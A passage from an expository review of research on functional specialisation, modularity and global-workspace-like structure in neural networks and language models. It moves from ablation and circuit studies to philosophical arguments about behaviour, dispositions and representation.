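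Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and changed their activations while the model did another task. If the problem was about the rubber duck, for example, they gave those neurons the activations they would have had for the iron chain. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Performance dropped by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 when they were in different domains. The pattern held in all six models.

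| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, so it dominates the headline figure. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant.

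The main experiment also feeds the neurons evidence for the wrong answer, which does more than disable them. Han and colleagues repeated it in Qwen2.5-32B but replaced each activation with its average. The drop within the language domain shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The selected neurons can therefore push the model towards a wrong answer, but the model can usually answer correctly without their normal signals.

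Swapping activations between two versions of a problem can also make the damage to other domains look too small. A neuron that responds to plural nouns may have the same activation for both versions of a physics problem. Swapping would then change nothing, even if the model needed the neuron. Averaging is a better test of this damage, and the language neurons still looked fairly selective under it. Tasks in other domains lost only 0.6 points, about a tenth of the drop on language tasks.

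The separation also depends on how many neurons one counts. Overlap was 5.4 times higher within domains than across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, 2.1 times higher for the top 1%, and 1.4 times higher for the top 5%. At 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 2.6%, so chance does not explain most of the sharing across domains. The most influential neurons are specialised, but neurons further down the ranking increasingly serve several domains, a pattern that modules with sharp boundaries would not produce.

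Han and colleagues also give one example of a double dissociation in ordinary text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat ageing would affect a rubber band, after zeroing the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time. Zeroing the language neurons left the physical reasoning sound but introduced grammatical mistakes, while zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons left the grammar intact but led to wrong conclusions. The example can only illustrate the main result, because it involves one question and a much larger ablation than the main experiment.

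### Shared words in questions and answers

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, such as words for feelings in social problems and for materials in physical ones. The neurons these tasks share might therefore respond to vocabulary and have little to do with reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first ran the same procedure on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got 77% of language pairs right, but only 3% to 9% of pairs in the three reasoning domains. Guessing would have given 25%. GPT-2 did worse than guessing on the reasoning pairs because it tended to prefer the same answer to both versions of a problem, which always gets the pair wrong. Its neurons grouped much more weakly than those in the large models, and most of the grouping disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. So the tasks and the procedure do not automatically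 produce four groups.

For the second check, they measured how similar the prompts were, using word counts, two kinds of word vector, and a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based on each measure, and scored the result on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The sentence model scored 0.39, and the other measures scored between 0.04 and 0.36. Whether two tasks shared a domain still predicted their neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each kind of similarity, but the effect was smallest when they controlled for sentence meaning.

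These checks cover the prompts but not the answers. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, where some neurons may simply promote particular words. Arithmetic tasks and many code tasks have numbers as answers, so they could share neurons that help produce digits. GPT-2 is a poor control for this because it rarely changed its answer between the two versions, which left few changes for answer-promoting neurons to explain. Posing every problem as a choice between "A" and "B" would help. If the four groups still appeared, the answer words could not be responsible.

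The language group may also be narrower than its name suggests. Five of its eight tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, including subject–verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found that different kinds of agreement share units. The other three tasks cover pronoun gender, words such as "any" that need a negative context, and categories such as "gems". A fairer test of a general language system would have fewer tasks about singular and plural.

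### Why another study found no single language circuit

Hanna and colleagues asked a similar question and got a less favourable answer. They compared five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, with five functional tasks, which concern its use. The formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, negative contexts, word categories and invented plurals. The functional tasks included recalling capital cities, keeping track of which object is in which box, and choosing a year later than a given one.

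For each task in each of five models, researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between whole attention heads and whole MLPs, that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. If models had a single formal-language system, the formal circuits should have shared many connections. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 15%, compared with 11% between a formal and a functional circuit. Apart from two nearly identical tasks about capitals, the clearest group was three functional tasks that involve keeping track of a situation.

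Functional tasks written in English require a model to process English, which might explain why their circuits overlap with those for formal tasks. To test this, the researchers added two tasks without ordinary language: arithmetic in symbols, and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these two tasks overlapped with the formal ones by about 9%, so shared language processing isn't the main reason for the overlap.

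Another measure, cross-task faithfulness, gave more support for a language system. It is the share of a model's performance on one task that the circuit for another task can reproduce. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. When the researchers clustered the tasks by these scores, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. Still, a typical formal circuit reproduced only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, well short of what a shared system for both tasks would reproduce.

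Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. The most important is probably the choice of units. Hanna and colleagues' circuits all included every MLP, so two tasks that used different neurons in the same MLP would look alike when compared by whole MLPs. They also repeated the analysis on what they call neurons, but these are the coordinates of the vectors that heads and MLPs add to the residual stream. Han and colleagues looked at the hidden units inside the MLPs, where specialisation could show up even if both tasks used the same MLP.

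Hanna and colleagues' measure of overlap is also lower when circuits differ in size. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, while the largest functional circuit contained 3.00%. Even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their overlap would be only about 24%. Han and colleagues avoided this by selecting the same number of neurons for every task in a model, but their choice of the top 0.1% favours a clear separation. With the top 5%, their ratio is 1.4, close to the ratio between Hanna and colleagues' 15% and 11%. That could be a coincidence, because the units differ.

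The models and tasks were different too. Hanna and colleagues used models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-2's results suggest that separate reasoning groups may appear only in models that can do the reasoning. Only two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks depend on grammatical number, compared with five of Han and colleagues' eight. Hanna and colleagues also put all functional tasks in one category, while Han and colleagues used three. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by looking for hidden neurons in the smaller models on Hanna and colleagues' tasks.

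### Reasoning about other minds

Social reasoning was the least clearly separated domain in Han and colleagues' study, and researchers who studied it more closely also found unclear boundaries. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, and pragmatics involves working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony.

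Their localisers compared stories that require theory of mind with similar stories that don't. In one theory-of-mind story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, so he will look in the wrong place. In the control story, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Both involve outdated information, but only the first is about someone's belief. In each of 20 models, the researchers selected up to 1% of units that responded differently to the two kinds of story. They set these units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing an equal number of units that responded most similarly to both kinds.

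Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than ablating the control units did, which supports the idea that the two abilities share units. But the difference was small. Theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical analysis, only 0.06 more than with the control units, so most of the damage seems to come from zeroing units in general. The control units were also not matched for activation size, so the objection about outliers applies here too.

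Other results make it doubtful that these units specialise in reasoning about minds. Ablation did not clearly lower scores on general language tests, but the researchers also couldn't show that it harmed pragmatics more than general language. Only three of the eight localisers they tried produced the predicted differences from the control. In selected models, ablation impaired object tracking through a text about as much as it impaired theory of mind. A model has to track where the keys are before it can infer where Tom thinks they are, so some of the units may track objects rather than beliefs.

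### Where the categories come from

All these studies start with a list of abilities to look for. Philosophers call such a list a cognitive ontology, meaning the mental states and processes that a theory assumes exist. Neuroscientists disagree about the right list for humans. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out that naming pictures, reading braille and judging whether words rhyme activate the same brain regions, although traditional theories treat them as distinct. The usual categories may be even less suitable for describing a transformer if they fit the brain badly.

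Much of this research defines "language" in terms of human neuroscience. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* defines formal linguistic competence as the computations in the human language network. This makes the question precise, but it limits the question to whether a model is divided like a brain, rather than how the model is divided. Hanna and colleagues note that some neuroscientists dispute the boundaries of the human language network. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner, so their assignments of tasks to brain networks are partly hypotheses.

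Their clustering result is some evidence that they did not simply impose the four domains, because the algorithm was given only which tasks shared neurons, and its groups mostly matched theirs. Findings from neuroscience also led to a prediction that could easily have failed, that code tasks would share neurons with mathematical ones. Computer code looks a lot like a language, but in humans it mainly engages the network used for mathematics and logic. In the models, code tasks did share many neurons with mathematical ones.

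However, the researchers told the algorithm to produce four groups and gave it only tasks chosen to fit four domains, so it could not have found a fifth, such as music or translation. A stronger test would let the algorithm choose the number of groups and would include tasks not sorted in advance, as well as hybrids such as a logic puzzle about what people believe.

Another approach is to find the groups first and name them afterwards. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped features from sparse autoencoders that responded similarly across a large collection of tasks. This gave 270 groups, which they call parcels, with names such as "Country Identification" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation". They linked the parcels to abilities listed in research on evaluating language models. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to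 an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

The researchers still made choices that affect the map. They tried between 10 and 300 groups and got their best score with 270. The parcels also depend on the underlying learned dictionaries, whose contents change with their size. And a parcel's name may be a poor guide to what it contributes. The "Country Identification" parcel was more active in false answers to questions about common misconceptions, but in true answers to plain factual questions.

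Sun and colleagues adjusted selected parcels of the map and raised the rate at which Gemma2-2B refused harmful requests on one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6%. The parcels are therefore useful for steering the model, though they may not be natural parts of it. It would help to know whether the 270 parcels fall within Han and colleagues' four domains or cut across them.

Han and colleagues suggest that brains and models might be divided alike because both benefit from avoiding interference. Learning arithmetic is less likely to disrupt grammar if the two depend on different neurons. Brains could save energy by activating few neurons for each task, but that wouldn't explain the division in models, whose training doesn't penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues compare this similarity to that between the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately. The comparison is imperfect, because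 language models learn from text that people wrote. If people tend to write about physics and feelings in different places and with different words, some of the division in models could come from human culture.

### Specialised but not encapsulated

On balance, large models have neurons that matter much more for some domains than for others, which is functional specialisation. The evidence is strong for grammar and formal reasoning, and weaker for social reasoning. This evidence does not establish informational encapsulation, because disabling a group of neurons shows which abilities depend on them, not what information they can use.

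The language neurons also can't be the whole of a model's language system. Disabling them lowered scores on the reasoning tasks by less than one percentage point. Those tasks were written mostly in words, so a model that could no longer interpret words would have failed them. The neurons must therefore do something narrower, such as helping to choose the grammatical form of the next word. Other parts of the network must interpret the question, and those parts may serve every domain.

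Han and colleagues' explanation does not require encapsulation either. In their example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may depend on logic, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet. Separate neurons can keep these computations from corrupting one another, but the computations still have to exchange results.

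## Evidence from wiring and access to information

Researchers use "modularity" for at least three properties. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies it to very pronounced functional specialisation. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) also defines a structural kind, in which units connect more densely within groups than between them. A third property is restricted access to information, which Fodor's modules have.

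A group of components can have a specialised function, dense internal wiring or restricted access to information without having the other two. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no direct connections to each other, so a group of them could specialise in grammar with no internal wiring while still reading the whole residual stream. The neurons in a transformer's first layer cannot use anything that later layers compute, but they are not connected to each other and do many different jobs. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports that a network can have densely connected groups that exchange information and hardly specialise.

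### Normalised cut

To measure wiring, researchers can treat a network as a graph in which the neurons are nodes and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, is the strength of a link. The normalised cut scores a proposed division of this graph into groups. For each group X, one adds up the links that leave it, W(X, rest), and divides by its volume, vol(X), which is the total strength of the links at each of its members. The score is the sum over all k groups:

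n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

A low score means the groups are well separated. Suppose a link of strength 5 joins units A and B, another of strength 5 joins C and D, and a link of strength 1 joins B and C. The natural division is {A, B} and {C, D}, which cuts only the weak link. The link strengths add up to 5 at A and 6 at B, so {A, B} has a volume of 11, as does {C, D}. The score is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. Dividing the units into {B, C} and {A, D} cuts both strong links and gives a score of 10/12 + 10/10, or about 1.83. The worst possible score for two groups is 2.

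*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to image classifiers, using an algorithm that looks for a good division of the neurons into 12 groups. If link strength were unrelated to the groups, each of 12 equal groups would send about 11/12 of its link strength outside, for a total score of about 11. Small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, and training usually lowered the score.

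A few unusually strong weights can produce clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the result. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. Small networks often scored better than all 50 of their shuffled versions, especially if they were trained with dropout, which switches off random units. Six large classifiers reliably scored better than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. A medium-sized classifier usually scored no better than its shuffled versions unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning, which removes weak weights.

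If a trained network divides into groups more cleanly than shuffled copies of it, then training arranged the weights that way, but the groups may still be far from separate. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the study, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of narrow digit pictures placed side by side. In one dataset both pictures showed the same digit, so either was enough to give the answer. In the other, the network had to add two digits and output the last digit of the sum, which should favour processing each picture separately. Networks trained on sums clustered more strongly relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but their raw clustering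 scores were no better, so the result supports the idea only modestly. The measure uses only the weights, so it cannot show what a cluster does.

### Dense groups that don't specialise

Béna and Goodman controlled a network's wiring to test whether wiring is a good guide to function. They built a network from two groups of 100 neurons, with every neuron connected to every other in its group, and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The only information each group needed from the other was therefore whether the other's digit was odd or even.

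The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups. They described the wiring with another common measure, Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For this network,

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p),

so Q is 0 when everything is connected and approaches 0.5 when the groups are separate.

Three measures of specialisation, including whether a group's activity depended mainly on its own digit, rose as the connections became sparser. Two of them began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, the point at which fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections remained in each direction. At Q = 0.35, which most people would call clearly modular wiring, the groups could show little or no specialisation. A plausible reason is that even a few hundred connections can carry much more than one fact about a digit, and nothing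 in training discourages the groups from using them.

The network was tiny and its task was artificial, so the thresholds won't transfer to other systems. But the result is a clear counterexample to inferring function from wiring, and it applies to networks that researchers train to have clusters. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, for example, builds on a method that encourages local groups by penalising long connections. It extends the method to networks trained by reinforcement learning and adds a step for working out what the resulting groups do, which Béna and Goodman's result shows is necessary.

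Language models are harder to draw as graphs. No single weight joins a neuron in one layer to a neuron in a later one, because their connection runs through the residual stream. The dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input vector measures the direct link between them. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion such pairs, nearly all with some link, and this measure leaves out the attention heads that move information between tokens. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) instead investigates how separable and specialised a transformer's neurons are.

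### Learned masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that clusters of units may not match functions, because several computations can share a unit while using different weights. They therefore looked for functions among the weights.

Researchers first trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. Then they chose a subtask and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The training rewarded correct answers on the subtask and penalised every weight the mask kept, so the remaining weights were a candidate module. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which shows whether the network depends on them.

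Csordás and colleagues studied whether networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when they need one function twice. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The masks for adding and multiplying shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. This suggests some specialisation, but multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if every addition weight had also served multiplication, only 26% of the weights in either mask would have been in both.

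The evidence about reuse is clearer. Recurrent and feedforward networks trained to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum, learned addition separately for each pair, although one adder could have served both. Removing the weights that a recurrent network needed for a + b cut its accuracy on that sum to 2% but left its accuracy on c + d at 100%. The feedforward network received one pair at a time so that it could share an adder, but after the same test its accuracy was 20% on a + b and 94% on c + d.

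Their explanation is that sharing an adder requires moving both pairs of numbers to the same place, and ordinary networks have to learn to do this with the same weights that do the adding. They found a similar failure in transformers trained on simple artificial commands. These transformers learned special weights for certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules covered every combination.

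A mask can also find a subnetwork that performs well in a network with random weights, so a successful mask may partly create the function it seems to reveal. Béna and Goodman, who used masks as one of their measures, checked for this and found that masks worked much better on trained networks. The inverted masks are even better evidence because they show what the original network loses without the subnetwork.

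Current language models are transformers, which apply the same weights to every token, so a component learned once is automatically available at every position. If layer 10 contains an adder, it can add numbers anywhere in the text. But a result from layer 20 cannot return to layer 10 during the same forward pass, so a model that has to add in both early and late layers may have to learn a second adder.

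### Experts by design

A mixture of experts doesn't restrict the information each expert can access. Any expert that the router selects receives the whole residual stream, including what other experts added in earlier layers.

The design also does not assign each expert a subject. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the router chooses experts based on the text and receives no task label. The paper calls such a model "cognitively impenetrable" because its weights and routing rule stay fixed across tasks. The term sounds like Fodor's encapsulation, but it describes the whole model and would apply even if all the experts shared all their information.

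*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) proves that a router can send separate tasks to specialised experts whose sizes depend on the complexity of their tasks. The proof works by choosing suitable weights, so it shows that this arrangement is possible but not that training will produce it. A trained router might instead sort tokens by spelling or punctuation, and sorting alone can make neurons look more selective than they are.

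In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) tried to make experts match human categories. They split the layers of an existing language model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, which correspond to networks in the human brain. They then trained the model with a curriculum designed to make each expert specialise.

Removing an expert substantially lowered scores on tests from its domain. Rerouting tokens, for example to favour the social expert over the logical one, changed the model's answers in the intended direction. Rerouting is a useful addition to ablation because the model still receives output from an expert, so a missing signal is less likely to explain any change. However, an expert may behave oddly on tokens it rarely processed in training.

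AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that removing the least relevant expert, such as the social expert during mathematics, improved scores. On two of the benchmarks, however, they reported the best result from removing either one expert or none, which can't be lower than the score with no expert removed. Picking the best of several noisy results also tends to raise the score, so some of the gain may come from the selection.

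Researchers tested the experts with localisers from neuroscience and found that they only partly match the human categories. The localisers generally picked out the intended experts, but AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind localiser did not pick out the social expert. They attribute this to the small number of stories in that localiser, which is reasonable, since other studies have also had trouble with theory-of-mind localisers.

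The experiment shows that a language model can perform well when its experts follow human categories. Because those categories came from the curriculum, it provides little evidence about whether a model would develop them unprompted. Han and colleagues' ordinary models are better evidence on that question. An informative control would be to train the same design with tasks assigned to the four experts at random. If removing an expert then had equally selective effects and the model scored just as well, the human categories would not be special.

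### A global workspace in Claude

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of the human mind holds that the brain has many specialised processors working largely in isolation, and that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude models have something similar, but they made no claim about whether the models have experiences.

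The researchers used the J-lens, which gives each token a direction that tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any point. They call the part of an activation that a few such directions can describe its "J-space" component. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Its contents look meaningful only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

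When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer. Swapping the "soccer" direction for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby". The model also had some control over the J-space's contents. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence while "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. Telling the model to ignore a concept was less effective, and made the concept more likely to appear than not mentioning it.

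The J-space also contains unstated steps in reasoning. When asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model represents "spider" there, and swapping this for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

One might object that these directions affect what the model outputs because the researchers chose them for exactly that. To address this, they also found representations of concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped each part separately:

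| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five reports | Answer matched the new hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space component made up only about 6% to 7% of the variation in the representations used for reports, and 10% to 15% for hidden steps, so its effects are large for its size. When the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6%, which suggests that most of its influence passes through the J-space. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions in reasoning.

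The evidence for broadcasting, in which many processes read the same representation, is weaker. If broadcasting occurs, replacing "France" with "China" in that representation should change the model's answers about capital, language and continent together. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, and 101 times when applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

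### Automatic processing and Fodor's limited access

To find out which tasks don't need the J-space, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. At the highest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still judge sentiment, recognise grammatical sentences and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and analogies became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read them from the text.

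Gurnee and colleagues describe the abilities that survived as "automatic". They admit that they can't reliably predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't. But under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space could never be wrong. Everyday intuition isn't a reliable substitute, since the model could still choose the right fact from a list but lost much of its ability to produce one for a trivia question.

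The closest parallel with Fodor is limited central access, his condition that the rest of the mind gets a module's results but few of its intermediate steps. To continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, Claude must keep track of the line's length. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any counts in the forties there with counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The pattern held across 11 passages.

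The model was therefore using information that was not in a reportable form. But a simple question made it reportable, whereas Fodor thought the mind's design keeps most of a module's intermediate steps inaccessible. For example, people can't become aware of the early stages of their own vision just because someone asks about them.

Limited access also differs from encapsulation, which restricts what can enter a process rather than what leaves it. In another experiment, which seems at first to show encapsulation, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. This looks a little like the Müller-Lyer illusion, with one process unaffected by what the rest of the system represents.

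However, the swap applied only at the tokens of the question. Attention heads could still read the Spanish passage, including everything outside the J-space that marked it as Spanish. The process that continues the text may have had access to "French" and given more weight to the passage, so the result doesn't demonstrate encapsulation.

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of encapsulated modules outside the J-space, whereas in Baars's theory the workspace exists to connect such modules. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses other differences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, regard the discovery as a landmark. But they expect the brain's workspace to have its own type of neuron, with long connections.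 The J-space is a set of directions across ordinary units that also carry other information, so nobody could find it by sorting neurons into those that belong to the workspace and those that don't.

Some attention heads seem to specialise in moving the workspace's contents between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that did this best. The model's success rate at reporting a concept they had inserted into its activations then fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce this rate. In ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

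In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but are not yet convinced that these form a single system. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might each be reportable through separate mechanisms, and the J-lens would pick up both because both affect future words. The experiment with attention heads could help settle this. If disabling some heads stopped the model from reporting numbers but not characters in a story, and disabling others did the reverse, the "workspace" would be at least two systems. If the same heads carried everything, the case for a single system would be stronger.

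## Evidence from behaviour alone

Gurnee and colleagues had to look inside Claude to find its workspace. But people usually learn about each other's minds without looking at any neurons, and some philosophers hold that having a belief is just behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. If they are right, a researcher could find out what a model believes from its behaviour, without mentioning modules, features or neurons.

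### Dispositions and the intentional stance

Gilbert Ryle gave the classic version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought people who look for the mind behind someone's behaviour make the same mistake as a visitor who has seen every college and library in Oxford and then asks where the University is. For Ryle, believing that the ice is thin means being disposed to skate carefully, to warn others, and to agree when someone says so. A disposition is a fact about what would happen, so a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

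One problem is that a belief has no typical behaviour of its own. Someone who believes the ice is thin and wants to fall through will skate straight to the middle. Any list of dispositions for that belief therefore has to mention what else the person believes and wants.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance avoids this problem by ascribing beliefs and desires together. One could predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move. Dennett holds that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs, whatever is inside it.

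Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark would help an opponent, although nothing in the program represented that rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together, but it was a real pattern in Dennett's sense because it allowed a shorter description of how the program played. Anyone who searched the program for a component that stored this belief would have found none, but would have been wrong to conclude that the description was false. A researcher who looks for a single feature or neuron behind each thing a model seems to believe could make the same mistake. But the description doesn't explain why the program moved its queen early, or what a programmer should change to stop it.

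Behaviourist psychologists explained behaviour by stimulus and response. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* recounts how psychologists moved on in the 1960s because this approach could not account for language learning, problem solving or working memory. The paper finds the same approach in most research on deep learning, including methods that explain an output only by which parts of the input affected it. It treats such explanations as complementary to those based on a system's internals.

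### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a hypothetical machine to argue that behaviour alone is not enough to show that a system is intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints the next sentence, B. If the judge replies with C, it finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints what follows. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour.

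A common objection is that nobody could build the table. Even if a judge has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to type 100 words, and the table needs a reply to each. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to behave sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

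That answer is good, but behaviour is still valuable evidence. If a table of whole conversations would be too large to build, a real system that can hold an open-ended conversation must produce its replies in a way that takes less storage. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* raises the same difficulty for a proposal by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel to build AIs that are not conscious. One version would make them more like look-up tables, and the essay casts doubt on whether such a system could be simple, small enough to build and still capable. Behaviour and a limit on size can together rule out a table of whole conversations, but they don't reveal what the system has instead.

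### Same outputs, different parts

Two small networks show why. Both output the size of a number without its sign, so 3 and −3 each give 3. Let φ set negative numbers to zero and leave the rest alone. The first network has two neurons and computes

φ(x) + φ(−x).

The second has one neuron and a direct path that carries x past it, much as a residual stream would. It computes

2φ(x) − x.

For an input of 3, the first network calculates 3 + 0 and the second calculates 6 − 3. For −3, both calculate 0 + 3. They give the same output for every number, so no behavioural experiment could distinguish them. But if someone switches off the φ(x) neuron in each and enters 3, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −3.

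Behavioural tests can also miss changes inside language models. Someone who tested only Pythia-1b's choice of verbs would probably not have noticed the shift between agreement heads during its training.

Behavioural experiments can rule out some accounts of how a model's components work. Pythia-1b made its agreement errors when a noun that differed in number from the subject came before the verb. A mechanism that used only the subject's number would not make these errors, so the other noun must interfere in some way. Behaviour can also show that a model has used some information, such as how many sheep a farmer has, but it can't show which components used it.

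### Memorising and representing

Some critics of language models think they resemble Block's machine with added randomness. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences from its training data. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this could just describe the models' task, which is to continue text according to the statistics of other text, or it could mean that their algorithm draws at random from a huge memorised table. Only the second reading conflicts with the view that models represent things.

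Machine-learning researchers often call any state between input and output a "representation", which would make that view trivially true. Yetman offers a stricter account. An internal state R of a system represents something, z, if

1. R carries information about z,
2. the system can exploit that information,
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

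The first condition uses mutual information,

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z and H(z|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If half of all subjects are plural, the uncertainty about a subject's number is one bit. A neuron that fires for all plural subjects and no others removes all of it, so it carries one bit. A neuron whose activity has nothing to do with number carries none.

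Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, because almost everything carries information about something else. A map of Toronto carries information about the printer's ink stock, but it represents only the streets, because people use it to find their way. The fourth condition draws on Craver's account of mechanisms, so behaviour alone can't establish that a system meets it.

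However, behaviour can make the look-up table less plausible. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, so researchers test models on cases that were not in their training data. In one study that Yetman describes, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or the shape of the board. Up to 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. When they retrained it without a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

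In the second study, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random. The researchers then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their relations to one another. The model was unlikely to have seen these pairs before, but it scored 36%.

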